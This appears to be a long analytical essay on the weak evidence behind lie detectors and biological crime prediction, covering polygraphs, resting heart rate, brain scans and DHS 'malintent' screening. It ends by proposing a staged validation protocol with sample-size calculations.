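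Several critics of the new programme spoke to *MIT Technology Review*, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the resulting article. Kyri Kotsoglou, a law professor, called the programme a misguided attempt to reduce something complex to something tangible. The psychologist Sophie van der Zee said that people who know how such a test works can beat it. Marion Oswald, another law professor, feared that officials would use the new devices as a psychological prop, in response to leaks and a "perceived lack of loyalty". George Maschke, a former army interrogator who failed an FBI polygraph and founded AntiPolygraph.org, makes a similar complaint about polygraphs. He says that officials have used them on and off since the 1990s to scare people out of talking to reporters, according to *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 590 The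 Answer.

### Admissions and the bogus pipeline

A defender of screening could accept nearly all of this criticism, including the remark about a prop, and still point to the polygraph's utility. The test may deter a spy from applying or an employee from copying a file, and it may lead people to admit things that no background check would have found. A security officer who obtains a confession to selling documents may not much care whether the chart was accurate.

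A machine can draw out real admissions without measuring anything, as psychologists showed half a century ago. In the bogus pipeline, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described in 1971, researchers attach electrodes to a volunteer and say that the equipment reads true attitudes from tiny muscle movements. To convince the volunteer, they have the machine display the volunteer's answers to some questions, which they secretly obtained beforehand. Then they ask about something embarrassing. In an early experiment by Sigall and Richard Page, white American students expressed less favourable views of Black Americans when they believed that the machine would expose a polite answer. Neal Roese and David Jamieson combined 31 published studies in 1993 and found that, overall, people gave less socially desirable answers under these conditions.

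Most of those studies could not show that the less flattering answer was the true one. In a 1978 study, Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi had an accomplice tip off participants about a test they were going to take, so the researchers knew the honest answer when they later asked participants whether anyone had given them information in advance. Participants attached to the fake machine were more likely to admit that someone had. Supporters of screening praise the polygraph for producing admissions, but a device with an AUC of 0.5 produced them here.

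The voice analysers in the Oklahoma jail detected lies badly, but they seem to have had a similar effect on drug users. JASON made the same point about voice analysis, writing that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be far cheaper and could still make people believe that a working lie detector was in the room.

An accurate machine and a fake one can both produce admissions, so the number of admissions is very weak evidence of which kind an agency has. To learn more, the agency could give the real test to a random half of its staff and a convincing imitation to the other half, using examiners who do not know which is which. If the real test produced a larger number of serious admissions that later proved true, the readings would be helping. If both halves admitted the same amount, belief in the machine would explain the admissions.

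A deterrent that relies on belief also works better on some people than on others. A clerk who has never read about the polygraph may find it terrifying, while a foreign intelligence service can tell its agents what the polygraph can and can't do, as the KGB did with Ames. The deterrent would then be weakest for the people the agency most wants to deter. Some evidence suggests that convincing people of the polygraph's power makes it more accurate, though the National Research Council calls the results mixed. Even if it does, a spy who has been briefed would be harder to convince than the clerk.

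Spies who were deterred are also hard to count, because they leave no more trace than rejected applicants do. Honest people may stay away for the same reason, and an agency that wants good engineers should take that loss into account. Admissions are easier to assess, because investigators can check them. If someone confesses to taking documents home, investigators can search the house for them. Such checks provide evidence independent of the confession and may expose false confessions.

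None of this helps an employee who fails the test without admitting anything. An agency that wanted only admissions would not need to keep the charts after the interview. If it suspends someone because of the score, it is relying on the test's accuracy, and other people's confessions, however many, are not evidence that this person lied.

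## Judge a claim to predict crime

There are few records of loyalty, but police and courts record arrests and convictions. A researcher can therefore measure people's bodies and check years later who was arrested or convicted. Several teams have done this and found real differences between people who later offended and those who did not. These differences may help to explain crime, but most are far too small to identify who will commit it.

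### A slow pulse at eighteen

For decades, almost every Swedish man had to attend an assessment for military service at about age 18. Staff measured his heart rate after he had rested lying down for five to ten minutes. In *A Longitudinal study of resting heart rate and violent criminality*, Latvala, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2015) matched these readings for 710,264 men with national conviction records covering an average of 18 years after the assessment. In that time, courts convicted 40,093 of the men of a violent crime, which included murder, robbery, threats, harassment and sexual offences.

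| Resting heart rate (beats a minute) | Men | Later convicted of violence | Not convicted of violence | First convictions per 10,000 men a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–60 | 132,595 | 7,634 (5.8%) | 124,961 (94.2%) | 34 |
| 61–67 | 137,117 | 8,076 (5.9%) | 129,041 (94.1%) | 33 |
| 68–74 | 155,687 | 9,163 (5.9%) | 146,524 (94.1%) | 32 |
| 75–82 | 145,354 | 8,146 (5.6%) | 137,208 (94.4%) | 30 |
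| 83–145 | 139,511 | 7,074 (5.1%) | 132,437 (94.9%) | 27 |

The yearly rate was about a quarter higher among men with the slowest pulses than among those with the fastest. When the researchers compared men of similar build, blood pressure, intelligence, psychiatric history and family background, the gap grew to 39%. It was 49% among the men whose physical fitness they could also account for.

If the army had flagged every man with a heart rate of 60 or below as a future violent offender, it would have been wrong about 124,961 of the 132,595 men it flagged, as far as the records show. It would also have missed 32,459 of the 40,093 men later convicted of violent crimes. It would have flagged 19.0% of the future offenders and 18.6% of everyone else. Of the men flagged, 5.8% would have later been convicted of a violent crime, compared with 5.6% if the army had picked the same number of men at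 random.

That comparison slightly understates how well heart rate predicts crime, because the men with slow pulses were followed for about two years less on average than those with fast ones. Their yearly rate was 34 per 10,000, against 31 for the whole sample. But allowing for the shorter follow-up only raises the AUC from about 0.51 to about 0.52. We would expect an AUC of 0.52 if future offenders' pulses were, on average, only about one beat a minute slower than other men's. A sample of 700,000 is large enough to establish a difference that small beyond reasonable doubt.

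The adjusted figure of 49% does not make the test useful either. If about 5% of men with a fast pulse are later convicted of a violent crime, a risk 49% higher is still below 8%.

Heart rate also predicts things other than crime. The men with the slowest pulses were more likely to need treatment after being assaulted, and 36% of them had an accident that led to treatment or death, compared with 30% of the men with the fastest pulses. Latvala and colleagues had expected this. One theory is that people with low arousal seek excitement, and another is that they feel less fear. Either could lead to a fight or a motorcycle crash, and the Swedish data could not show which theory was right. A slow pulse is therefore at best a weak sign of risk-taking, and "criminal propensity" would be a misleading label for it because crime is one of the less common results of risk-taking.

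The association between low resting heart rate and offending has held up well. *Lower autonomic arousal as a risk factor for criminal offending* (2024) found that, among Swedish women who had gone through the same military assessment, those with the slowest pulses were 35% more likely to have a conviction of any kind than those with the fastest. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 4% to 76%, because fewer women were assessed. In *Does Resting Heart Rate at Age 18 Distinguish General and Violent Offending*, Jennings, Piquero and Farrington (2013) also found a link in 411 London men followed to the age of 50. In the meta-analysis *Heart rate and skin conductance associations with physical aggression*, de Looff, Cornet and colleagues (2022) call resting heart rate the best-replicated biological correlate of antisocial behaviour.

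Courts, however, mostly want forecasts about people who already have a record. *Low autonomic arousal as a risk factor for reoffending* studied 407,533 convicted Swedish men and found a weaker link between a slow pulse and crime in this group. The men with slow pulses had a 17% higher risk of reoffending and a 23% higher risk of a violent offence.

### From a gap between averages to a test

Many studies report only how far apart the averages of two groups are, in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, there is a simple conversion:

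AUC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

Here *d* is the gap measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The formula comes from comparing one offender with one other person, both picked at random. The offender's score minus the other person's will average *d*, with a standard deviation of √2 because both scores vary. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive.

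| Gap between the averages (standard deviations) | AUC | Share of offenders caught when 10% of other people are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.54 | 13% |
| 0.33 | 0.59 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 76% |

The first two rows are real heart-rate results from a 2019 meta-analysis of children with serious behaviour problems. *Increased cardiac vagal tone in childhood-only, adolescent-only, and persistently antisocial teenagers* mentions this meta-analysis as an exception in a literature that otherwise agrees. The gap of 0.33 was not statistically significant. It came from five studies comparing other children with those who had conduct disorder, a pattern of persistent aggression and rule-breaking. The gap of 0.14 came from eight correlational studies and was significant. Significance only indicates whether a gap is likely to be real, so the 0.14 gap is better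 established but would make the worse test because it is smaller.

### Three-year-olds and an unpleasant noise

*Association of Poor Childhood Fear Conditioning and Adult Crime* (Gao, Raine and colleagues, 2010) drew on 1,795 children who had taken a test of fear conditioning at age three. In such a test, the child repeatedly hears a harmless tone followed by a loud, unpleasant noise. Most children learn to expect the noise, and their palms start to sweat at the tone alone. Twenty years later, 137 of the 1,795 had a criminal record. The researchers compared them with 274 who had no record and who matched them in sex, ethnicity and social adversity.

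The future offenders had sweated significantly less at the warning tone. The psychiatrist Sterzer (2010) explains in *Born to Be Criminal?*, an editorial on the study, that on average they showed no sign of having learned the connection. Because the children were tested at age three, a life of crime can't have changed their reactions, as it could have in a study of adult prisoners. But the result doesn't prove that weak conditioning causes crime. Sterzer points out that nobody had systematically assessed the children's nutrition, their parents' child-rearing methods or their mothers' stress, any of which might affect both conditioning and later crime.

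Medical Xpress' *Fearless kids more likely to be adult criminals* (2009) reported that none of the adults with a criminal record had shown a normal fear response. This claim about each of 137 people was based on their average response, which was zero. The average would be zero if every child failed to react, but also if some reacted normally and others reacted more to a sound that had never come before the noise. Gao corrected the impression in an interview carried by ABC News' *'Fearless' 3-Year-Olds Might Be Tomorrow's Criminals*, saying that "not all criminals have the early fear conditioning deficits" and that not all poor conditioners become criminals.

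Suppose the two groups' average reactions differed by half a standard deviation, and a health service flagged children whose reactions were as weak as those of the bottom fifth of non-offenders. In a cohort like this one, it would flag about 50 of the 137 future offenders and 332 of the other 1,658 children. About 87% of the flagged children would have no criminal record by age 23. Sterzer likewise wrote that such markers apply only to groups and are not specific enough for screening individuals.

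A developer would also have to know which reaction to look for. In *Early Temperamental and Psychophysiological Precursors of Adult Psychopathic Personality* (2007), Glenn, Raine and colleagues, three of whom later worked on the conditioning study, predicted that very young children who grew up to be psychopathic would show low arousal. They found the opposite, so a clinic that flagged the calmest toddlers as future psychopaths would have looked for the wrong reaction. Both studies can be right, since this one related general arousal to psychopathy, while the conditioning study related learning to fear a tone to having a criminal record.

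### Brain activity and rearrest

The brain study that attracted most attention is *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*, by Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues (2013). The researchers scanned 96 men in two New Mexico prisons before their release, while the men did a test of impulse control. The men had to press a button as fast as they could when the letter X appeared on a screen, which was 84% of the time, and hold back when the letter was K. They wrongly pressed on about a quarter of the Ks. The researchers measured how strongly the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps people notice and correct mistakes, responded to these errors.

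Over the next few years, police rearrested 60% of the men in the half with the weaker response and 46% of those in the other half. The link remained after the researchers allowed for age, psychopathy scores, drug and alcohol problems and the number of errors. They said that low activity roughly doubled the odds of rearrest.

Despite the doubled odds, a parole board that used the two halves as forecasts would have learned little. With 48 men in each half, it would have been right about 29 of the men it expected to be rearrested and 26 of those it expected to stay free, or 57% of all the men. If it had predicted that everyone would be rearrested, it would have been right about 53% of them.

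Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, raised the more basic objection that the original team had judged its model on the same 96 men used to fit it. Because the team had published its data, Poldrack and a colleague reran the analysis with cross-validation. They measured the errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. A forecast of 60%, for example, scores 0.16 if police rearrest the man and 0.36 if they don't. A model that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding the brain measure lowered the score to 0.207, and adding age as well lowered it to 0.203.

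So the brain measure did provide some information about men outside the fitted data, but it reduced the error by only about 3%. Aharoni and colleagues were cautious about predictions for individuals. They doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing risk assessments, and thought any legal use would fit best in decisions such as access to treatment. In a 2014 reanalysis, they reported that, given two men, one of whom reoffended, their model correctly identified him more than 75% of the time with the brain measure and 68% of the time without it. Poldrack told a reader that this analysis still did not test new cases the way his had.

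*The Neuroprediction of Recidivism* (2021), a dissertation by Allen supervised by Aharoni, tested the original model on a much larger sample of 290 other men and 248 women. Among the men, the brain measure did not significantly improve on predictions from age and psychopathy scores over four years, whether the outcome was any felony, a non-violent felony or a violent one. Over a longer period, it was marginally linked to violent rearrest. Among the women, the measure helped predict non-violent rearrest, but in the opposite direction. Stronger activity was associated with higher risk, and adding the measure raised the AUC from 0.681 to 0.695.

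Allen suggests that impulse control may work differently in men and women, and some earlier research supports this. The result for women could also be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.046 in a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in one direction. A test that allowed for either direction would have given about 0.09, and the earlier work on men gave no reason to expect an effect in this direction. The team deserves credit for reporting the failure plainly, given the project's close ties to the original study.

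*Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) reports results that look better. The study combined brain scans with EEG, and its best model reached 83% accuracy. But its 45 men were a subset of the original 96, so they can't serve as an independent check.

*The role of intimate partner violence perpetrators' resting state functional connectivity*, a 2024 study of men who had been violent to their partners, reported that a model based on brain scans predicted official reoffending with 75% accuracy. The model's precision (positive predictive value) was 82% for predictions that a man would not reoffend and zero for predictions that he would. If all three figures describe the same forecasts, the model flagged roughly one man in twelve, none of whom reoffended, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been more accurate, at about 83%.

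### What a signal has to add

A person's age, sex and past convictions can be found without a scanner. Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues call age one of the best predictors of antisocial behaviour in *Age of gray matters*. Allen cites US federal figures showing that, within eight years of release, police rearrested 67.6% of offenders released at 21 or younger and 13.4% of those released at 65 or older. That gap is nearly four times the gap between the two halves of the New Mexico sample.

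Sex is another strong predictor. Of the 137 offenders in the fear-conditioning study, 131 were men. If about half of the 1,795 children were boys, predicting offending from sex alone would have given an AUC of about 0.75. On the same assumption, the boys' risk was some twenty times the girls', but roughly 85% of the boys had no record at 23. Even a predictor this strong is therefore a very poor basis for accusing anyone.

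A new signal therefore has to improve a forecast that already uses these facts. Suppose a court's questionnaire has an AUC of 0.70, which corresponds to a gap of 0.74 standard deviations between the average scores of people who reoffend and people who don't. If a second measure is independent of the first, the gap for the best combination of the two is the square root of the sum of their squared gaps.

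| Measure added to the questionnaire | Its own gap | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.700 |
| A signal as weak as heart rate in the Swedish men | 0.08 | 0.701 |
| A signal with a gap of 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.717 |
| A signal with a gap of 1 | 1 | 0.811 |

Real signals often overlap with what the questionnaire covers, and then they usually add less. Impulsive people, for example, may already have more convictions.

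Supporters of brain measures can cite larger gains. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (2026) puts the accuracy of current risk tools at 65–75%. In one study it describes, predictions were 68–75% accurate, mostly because of past convictions, long-term cannabis use and a tendency to lash out. Adding biological measures raised the accuracy to 72–80%. A gain of four or five points would matter to a prison service that makes thousands of decisions, if it held up in new people. The New Mexico model's record is a reason to wait for a test in new people before relying on the gain.

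A court needs a tool to give accurate probabilities as well as separate the two groups. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, a review of validation studies, distinguishes this accuracy, known as calibration, from the ability to separate the groups. If a tool gives 1,000 people a 30% risk of reoffending, about 300 of them should reoffend. A tool can rank everybody well and still overstate every probability, which matters when someone's sentence depends on the number.

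### Arrest as a label

None of these studies observed crime directly. The Swedish researchers counted convictions, and the New Mexico team counted arrests. Both counts depend on what people do, but also on who reports it, where the police patrol and whom they choose to stop.

The difference between committing a crime and being convicted of one can create a link between a body signal and crime where none exists. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men with a slow pulse commit an assault, and so do 100 of 1,000 men with a fast one. If the men with slow pulses are bolder and take fewer precautions, the police might catch 60 of the slow-pulse offenders and only 40 of the others. A study based on convictions would then find a 50% higher risk in men with slow pulses, about the same as the adjusted Swedish figure, even though both groups committed the same number of assaults and the signal predicted only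 who got caught.

Policing can have the same effect even when people don't differ in boldness. If officers search young men in one district five times as often as in another, they will make more arrests there for the same conduct. Any bodily feature that is more common in that district, perhaps because of poor sleep, medication or hard physical work, will then appear to predict crime. Police using a program trained on those arrests would return to the same people, and the new arrests would seem to confirm its predictions.

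Latvala and colleagues acknowledge that convictions miss undetected crime. They reply that nobody has shown how heart rate would affect the chance of a conviction, that they adjusted for intelligence and social class, and that hospital records of injuries, which don't depend on the courts, showed a similar pattern. The injury records are good evidence that a slow pulse goes with risk-taking, but weaker evidence about violence, because they cover people hurt in assaults or accidents, not attackers.

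A better approach is to measure offending in more than one way. Murray, Hallal and colleagues (2016) followed 3,618 young people in a Brazilian city for *Low resting heart rate is associated with violence in late adolescence*, using both official records and the participants' own reports of crimes. People may hide offences from researchers or boast of ones they never committed, but those errors have little to do with where the police patrol. A link between a body signal and crime is therefore harder to attribute to policing if it appears in both kinds of data.

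A program trained on photographs may learn the wrong differences even if the labels are accurate. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, researchers in Shanghai, reported that a neural network could tell criminals from other men with about 90% accuracy using only identity photographs. Of their 1,856 pictures, those of criminals came from the police and the rest from the internet. Critics noticed that in the published examples the non-criminals seemed to be smiling faintly and the criminals frowning. A man who chooses a picture for a company website has a reason to look pleasant. The network could have reached its score by learning such differences in how people pose and who selects the picture. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed photographs of both groups taken by the same people, for the same purpose, before anyone had committed a crime.

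### The search for "malintent"

Researchers can count how often predictions about the next twenty years turn out wrong. It is harder to check whether a system can detect intent, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to do in the late 2000s. Its Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) project was meant to find travellers who intended to cause harm, a state that officials called "malintent".

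The system's contactless sensors recorded body heat, breathing, heart rate and fleeting facial expressions, according to Defense Daily. The theory was that someone planning harm would behave oddly or show unusual bodily reactions. DHS said an algorithm would use these cues to make an "objective recommendation for secondary screening", and staff would still make the critical decisions. Even an objective algorithm could flag every traveller who is afraid of flying.

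*Homeland Security Department Testing "Pre-Crime" Detector*, a post by holy_calamity on the technology site Slashdot, quotes a New Scientist report on a trial with 140 volunteers. A Department of Homeland Security spokesman put the system's accuracy at about 78% for malintent and 80% for deception. Scientific American later reported about 70% accuracy in laboratory tests. If the 78% applied equally to people with and without a hostile task, the system would send 220 of every 1,000 innocent travellers for further checks.

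The larger problem is that some volunteers in the trial had instructions to act suspiciously. Scientific American describes tests in which DHS told some of the people passing through to carry out a "disruptive act". The researchers therefore knew for certain who had which task. But a volunteer with such a task has permission, no victim and no reason to fear arrest. The volunteer also has something extra to remember, and anyone told to act suspiciously will presumably try to look suspicious, while a real attacker tries not to. A sensor that detected the extra mental effort or the acting would score well in the trial but might be useless at an airport.

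Thomas Ormerod, a psychologist who studies security screening, doubted that role-players resembled real terrorists. He also warned that passengers and staff would behave differently if they knew about the test. DHS planned to move the system out of the laboratory in July 2011 for what Defense Daily called a limited user evaluation. That year officials said they were still analysing field test results. The project appears to have ended without a published figure for its accuracy on real travellers.

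Even a field trial would have been hard to score because, as with VibraImage, a flagged person who then does nothing may be innocent or may have lost courage. Suppose officers question a flagged man, find nothing and let him board. Their notes will be the same whether he was anxious about his mother's operation or had just given up a plan to commit a crime, and their questioning may have prevented the crime that would have shown which it was.

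Misses are no easier to count. If a woman walks through the checkpoint unflagged and attacks someone eight months later, the system failed only if she already had the intention at the checkpoint. Investigators can sometimes find out whether she did, because she may already have bought materials, written to accomplices or packed a weapon. Such traces are good evidence of a plan, and they are independent of anything a camera recorded. But there are none when the plan was still only a thought, which is when a detector of intentions would be most useful.

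## Design a study that would settle the matter

The Department of Homeland Security's search for "malintent" produced no published accuracy figure for real travellers. A validation study is less likely to end without one if its designers decide, before testing anyone, which results would justify continuing and which would lead them to stop.

A lie about a known incident is the easiest claim to test. Imagine that the developer of a camera system for police puts this in writing:

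> When police ask adults whether they committed a particular theft, version 3.1 of the system, at a fixed threshold, will flag at least 80% of those who falsely deny it and at most 10% of those who truthfully deny it.

The percentages are a choice, and a court might want stricter ones. The system then has to pass ten stages. If it fails one, the developer can either give up or change the system and start again with new participants.

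| Stage | Condition for going on |
|---|---|
| 1. Written claim | Two outsiders read 20 sample cases and agree on the right verdict in each |
| 2. Laboratory test of other causes | The system flags at most 13 of 100 frightened truthful people, 13 of 100 who are thinking hard and 13 of 100 who are surprised |
| 3. Frozen system | An outside laboratory runs the stored version and gets the developer's scores |
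| 4. Main trial on new people | The system flags at least 87 of 100 liars and at most 12 of 200 truthful people |
| 5. Full report | The report accounts for everyone who enrolled, and at most 10% of results are inconclusive |
| 6. Results by group | The system flags at most 13 of 100 truthful people in each group that police are likely to test |
| 7. Motivated examinees | The system flags at least 87 of 100 liars who have practised beating it |
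| 8. Independent repeat | A second team, with new people and a different staged theft, gets the system through stages 4 to 7 |
| 9. Sealed field trial | The claimed error rates hold for real suspects, and independent evidence settles at least 80% of cases |
| 10. Monitoring | Error rates in routine use stay within the claim |

### Before the main trial

The outsiders at the first stage look for cases the question's wording does not settle. A cashier who took $50 from the till and meant to return it might sincerely deny having stolen anything. If the outsiders disagree about the cashier, the developer has to change the question, perhaps to "Did you take $50 from the till?" Such cases are much harder to settle fairly once the results are in.

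At the second stage, researchers run a mock crime and divide the truthful volunteers at random into four groups. The first group answers the questions calmly. People in the second hear that the examiner already suspects them and that anyone who fails will have to give a speech to an audience. The third group has to remember a seven-digit number while answering, and the fourth gets unexpected questions. The researchers also need to ask people how frightened they were, since a low rate of false alarms means little if the threat of a speech worried nobody.

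The table sets a limit for each group because a significance test on a small sample can miss a large difference between calm and frightened people. If 2 of 20 calm people and 6 of 20 frightened people fail, the difference is not statistically significant, although the frightened people failed three times as often. To make some of the liars less nervous, the study should also give them time to rehearse and assure them that the examiner will believe them. If the system catches only the nervous liars, it is probably detecting nervousness rather than deception.

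Freezing the system means fixing the software, the threshold, the camera, the script of questions and the rules for discarding a bad recording. Someone other than the developer should hold the frozen version. The researchers then preregister the trial by publishing the plan, including the number of participants and the main analysis, before they collect any data.

### The main trial

One member of staff draws lots to decide who will steal the money and keeps the list. Another, who has not seen the list, reads out the questions, and the software scores the recordings. A hidden camera confirms who took the money, because some people assigned to steal may not go through with it. Nobody compares the scores with the list until every score is on file.

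Withdrawals can distort even a randomised trial. The National Research Council expected participants told to deceive to withdraw more often than the others. If the most anxious of them leave, a test that depends on anxiety will look less accurate than it is. Other patterns of withdrawal may make it look more accurate. Researchers should therefore report how many liars and how many truthful participants withdrew.

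The Korean polygraph experiment showed that an accuracy figure can depend heavily on how researchers count inconclusive results. This trial counts an inconclusive result for a liar as a failure to flag. It also caps inconclusive results at 10% overall, so a developer cannot keep the error rate low by having the software return one for every difficult case.

The council's committee required a study to describe its procedures well enough for others to repeat the basics, and to give enough data to calculate accuracy. Most of the laboratory studies it found reported results at only one or two thresholds, so readers could not see how many more truthful people would fail if the test had to catch more liars. An anonymous table of every participant's score, verdict and true status would solve that. Medical researchers already have a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, STARD 2015. Its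 items include a diagram of what happened to every participant and an account of how the researchers handled indeterminate results.

A second set of 100 liars prepares to beat the system. They can read published advice, practise on the device with feedback and earn a substantial bonus for passing. Some truthful people should get the same coaching. Testing only unprepared liars could overstate the system's accuracy. The National Research Council makes the same point about airport X-ray machines, whose accuracy can look impressive as long as nobody has tried to disguise a weapon.

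### How many people it takes

If the real false alarm rate is *f*, the chance that *n* truthful people all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *f*, researchers need enough people for this chance to fall to 5% or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*), or roughly 3 ÷ *f*

| False alarm rate to rule out | Truthful people needed if none fails | Truthful people needed if one fails |
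|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.08% | about 3,750 | about 5,930 |

The last row is the limit for the imaginary laboratory that wanted to catch eight of its ten spies with no more than eight false alarms. The laboratory studies of the polygraph in the council's review averaged about 60 examinations each, including both guilty and innocent people. If 30 of the 60 were innocent and none failed the test, the true false alarm rate could still be 9%, more than 100 times the spy laboratory's limit. Testing 375 people ten times each would not replace testing 3,750 people, because someone who is afraid of the examiner in one test may be afraid in all ten.

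In practice, 3,750 people are still too few, because even a very good test will occasionally flag a truthful person. If a test's real false alarm rate were 0.04%, half the limit, there would be only a 22% chance of testing 3,750 truthful people without a false alarm. To give that test about an 80% chance of passing, researchers would have to test about 24,300 truthful people and allow up to 12 false alarms.

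Sensitivity is calculated the same way, using liars instead of truthful people. If the test catches a share *s* of liars, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is *s*ⁿ. Catching 14 liars without a miss is enough to show a sensitivity above 80%, because a test with a sensitivity of 80% would do so only about 4.4% of the time (0.80¹⁴). But a test that catches 90% of liars would catch 14 in a row only 23% of the time. The main trial therefore uses 100 liars and allows up to 13 misses. A test with a sensitivity of 80% would meet that standard less than 5% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 90% would meet it 88% of the time.

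For the 200 truthful people, the limit is 12 false alarms. A test that flags 10% of truthful people would meet that limit about 3% of the time, and one that flags 5% would meet it about 80% of the time. The second set of 100 liars brings the core trial to 400 people. A test that catches 90% of both kinds of liar and flags 5% of truthful people would meet all three limits only about 61% of the time, so a developer who is confident of those figures should pay for a larger trial.

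Comparing groups requires even more people. If 20% of truthful people in one group fail the test and 10% in another do, researchers need about 200 truthful people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Real suspects and sealed results

Neither laboratory can reproduce the fear of prison, so police have to test real suspects, and the results have to stay secret.

In a sealed field trial, the software saves each score to a file that the examiner, the detective and the prosecutor cannot open. Detectives investigate as they would without the test. Nobody can interrogate a suspect harder for failing, so the score cannot influence who confesses. Later, reviewers who have not seen the scores decide who committed the theft from footage, recovered goods and other physical evidence. The researchers also need their own forms for recording evidence. The National Research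 Council observes that staff tend to record accurately what they need for their own work, but often leave out what a researcher will want later.

Some cases will never be settled. If evidence settles 400 of 500 cases and the system was right in 360 of them, its accuracy over all 500 lies between 72% and 92%, depending on how it did in the other 100. If evidence settles only 250 and the system was right in 225, it was still right in 90% of the settled cases, but its accuracy over all 500 could be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

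The council described an even more demanding experiment for screening. An agency would randomly assign staff to a normal polygraph test or to one in which the examiner unknowingly reads the recordings of someone in the next room. The agency would file the results away and collect independent evidence about everyone in the same way. It would then count how many spies each version found for every false alarm. If other people's recordings worked just as well, the examinees' own body signals would add nothing. In 2003 the committee found no field experiments in the research on polygraph accuracy.

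Once police adopt the system, suspects have a reason to learn tricks to beat it, and detectives may rely too heavily on its verdict. Police should investigate a random sample of suspects who pass as thoroughly as those who fail, since otherwise they will seldom discover whom the system missed. They also need a rule for suspending it. For example, they should stop using the system if, among 200 suspects later cleared by other evidence, it had flagged 30 or more, because a system with a false alarm rate of 10% would do that less than 2% of the time. An updated version of the software counts as a new system and has to go through the main trial again.

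### Loyalty and future crime need different studies

Researchers can't instruct a volunteer to become disloyal as they can instruct one to lie, so a study of loyalty can check only defined conduct. The most serious conduct, such as spying, is too rare for a practical study. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, researchers who need 100 spies have to test about 100,000 employees and wait until investigators have found every spy among them. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames spied for nine years before his arrest.

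It is more practical to study a more common offence. An agency could ask staff whether they copied classified files to a private device in the past year, seal the test scores and then check everyone's computer logs. If 2% had done it, 5,000 employees would include about 100 offenders. But an agency with such good logs hardly needs the test for this offence. It wants the test for conduct that leaves no trace, and the study would not directly measure how well the test detects such conduct.

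Agencies could learn something from files they already have. The National Research Council suggests comparing the old screening charts of employees who later broke computer security rules with those of colleagues who did not. It also proposes checking whether the scores of applicants an agency hired are related to later violations. A clear relationship would be good evidence for the test, but finding none would be weaker evidence against it, because the agency would have turned away the applicants with the worst scores.

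Testing whether a body signal predicts crime requires following a representative group of people for many years. Researchers record the signal at the start and keep it sealed until the follow-up ends, so that no police officer or parole board treats anyone differently because of it. Comparing prisoners with other people is quicker, but as the council notes of such designs, it cannot give the probability of a future act, because it does not follow a representative group over time.

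The study should also test whether the signal improves on forecasts made from existing records. Before the follow-up begins, the researchers record two forecasts for each person, one based on age, sex and past convictions, and another that adds the signal. At the end, they check whether the second forecast separates offenders from others better than the first, and whether its probabilities match the observed rates of offending. They should count confidential reports of offending as well as convictions.

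The numbers the study needs depend on what the developer claims. Suppose a developer claims that at least 80% of the people its system flags will commit a violent crime within ten years. If the system flags 2% of people, the study needs about 5,000 participants to get 100 who are flagged, and at least 87 of those 100 would have to offend to support the claim. Fewer than 6 in 100 of the Swedish conscripts with the slowest pulses were convicted of a violent crime over roughly 20 years.

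### Cost, realism and ethics

The core laboratory trial would be inexpensive for the agencies that buy these systems. At an assumed $1,000 a person, testing 400 people would cost $400,000, and testing the 24,300 truthful people needed for the spy test would cost about $24 million. The American airport programme that looked for signs of bad intent had cost $900 million by 2013.

The cost of field trials is harder to defend. The National Research Council accepted that they would need a large staff and perhaps purpose-built rooms, and that independent evidence of the truth might be unobtainable however much was spent. It also thought there might be no way to assign people to lie when the stakes are high. A sealed trial avoids this problem by using lies that suspects tell anyway, but it loses the certainty that random assignment provides. The protocol requires success in both the laboratory and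 the field because their weaknesses are opposite.

Agencies object to sealing results on ethical grounds. They trust the polygraph from experience, and might think it irresponsible to withhold a failed result while a spy goes on working. But when spies are rare, nearly everyone who fails is loyal, and the agency would continue its ordinary security checks. Doctors once raised similar objections to withholding promising treatments from some patients, and medical researchers spent half a century developing ways to run trials despite them. One method that would also work here is to have an independent committee review the results during the trial, with the power to stop it early.

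Suspects need protection as well. Someone in a police station may not feel free to refuse to take part, so a lawyer rather than a detective should ask for consent, and prosecutors should never learn who declined. American courts already hold that a defendant's refusal to take a polygraph cannot count as evidence of guilt, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The sealed file also needs legal protection, or a prosecutor may demand it.

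A developer could fairly object that almost nothing in policing has passed ten stages, and that eyewitnesses and detectives' hunches certainly have not. Partial validation can still support limited uses. A system that had passed the first eight stages could reasonably help a detective decide which of five suspects to interview first, if failing the test had no other consequence for a suspect. The police would have to use the validated version and ask the same kind of question it was validated on.

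A method approved for a limited use may spread to others. More than 30 US states came to require regular polygraph tests for convicted sex offenders after release, according to Issues in Science and Technology, although polygraph research mostly concerns single known incidents. The approval should therefore name the permitted use and expire on a fixed date unless new evidence supports renewing it.

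### What American law asks for

American courts ask some of the same questions. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether a technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. The ten stages would give a judge direct evidence on testing, error rates and standards. But *Daubert* sets no maximum error rate and does not require an independent repeat or a field trial.

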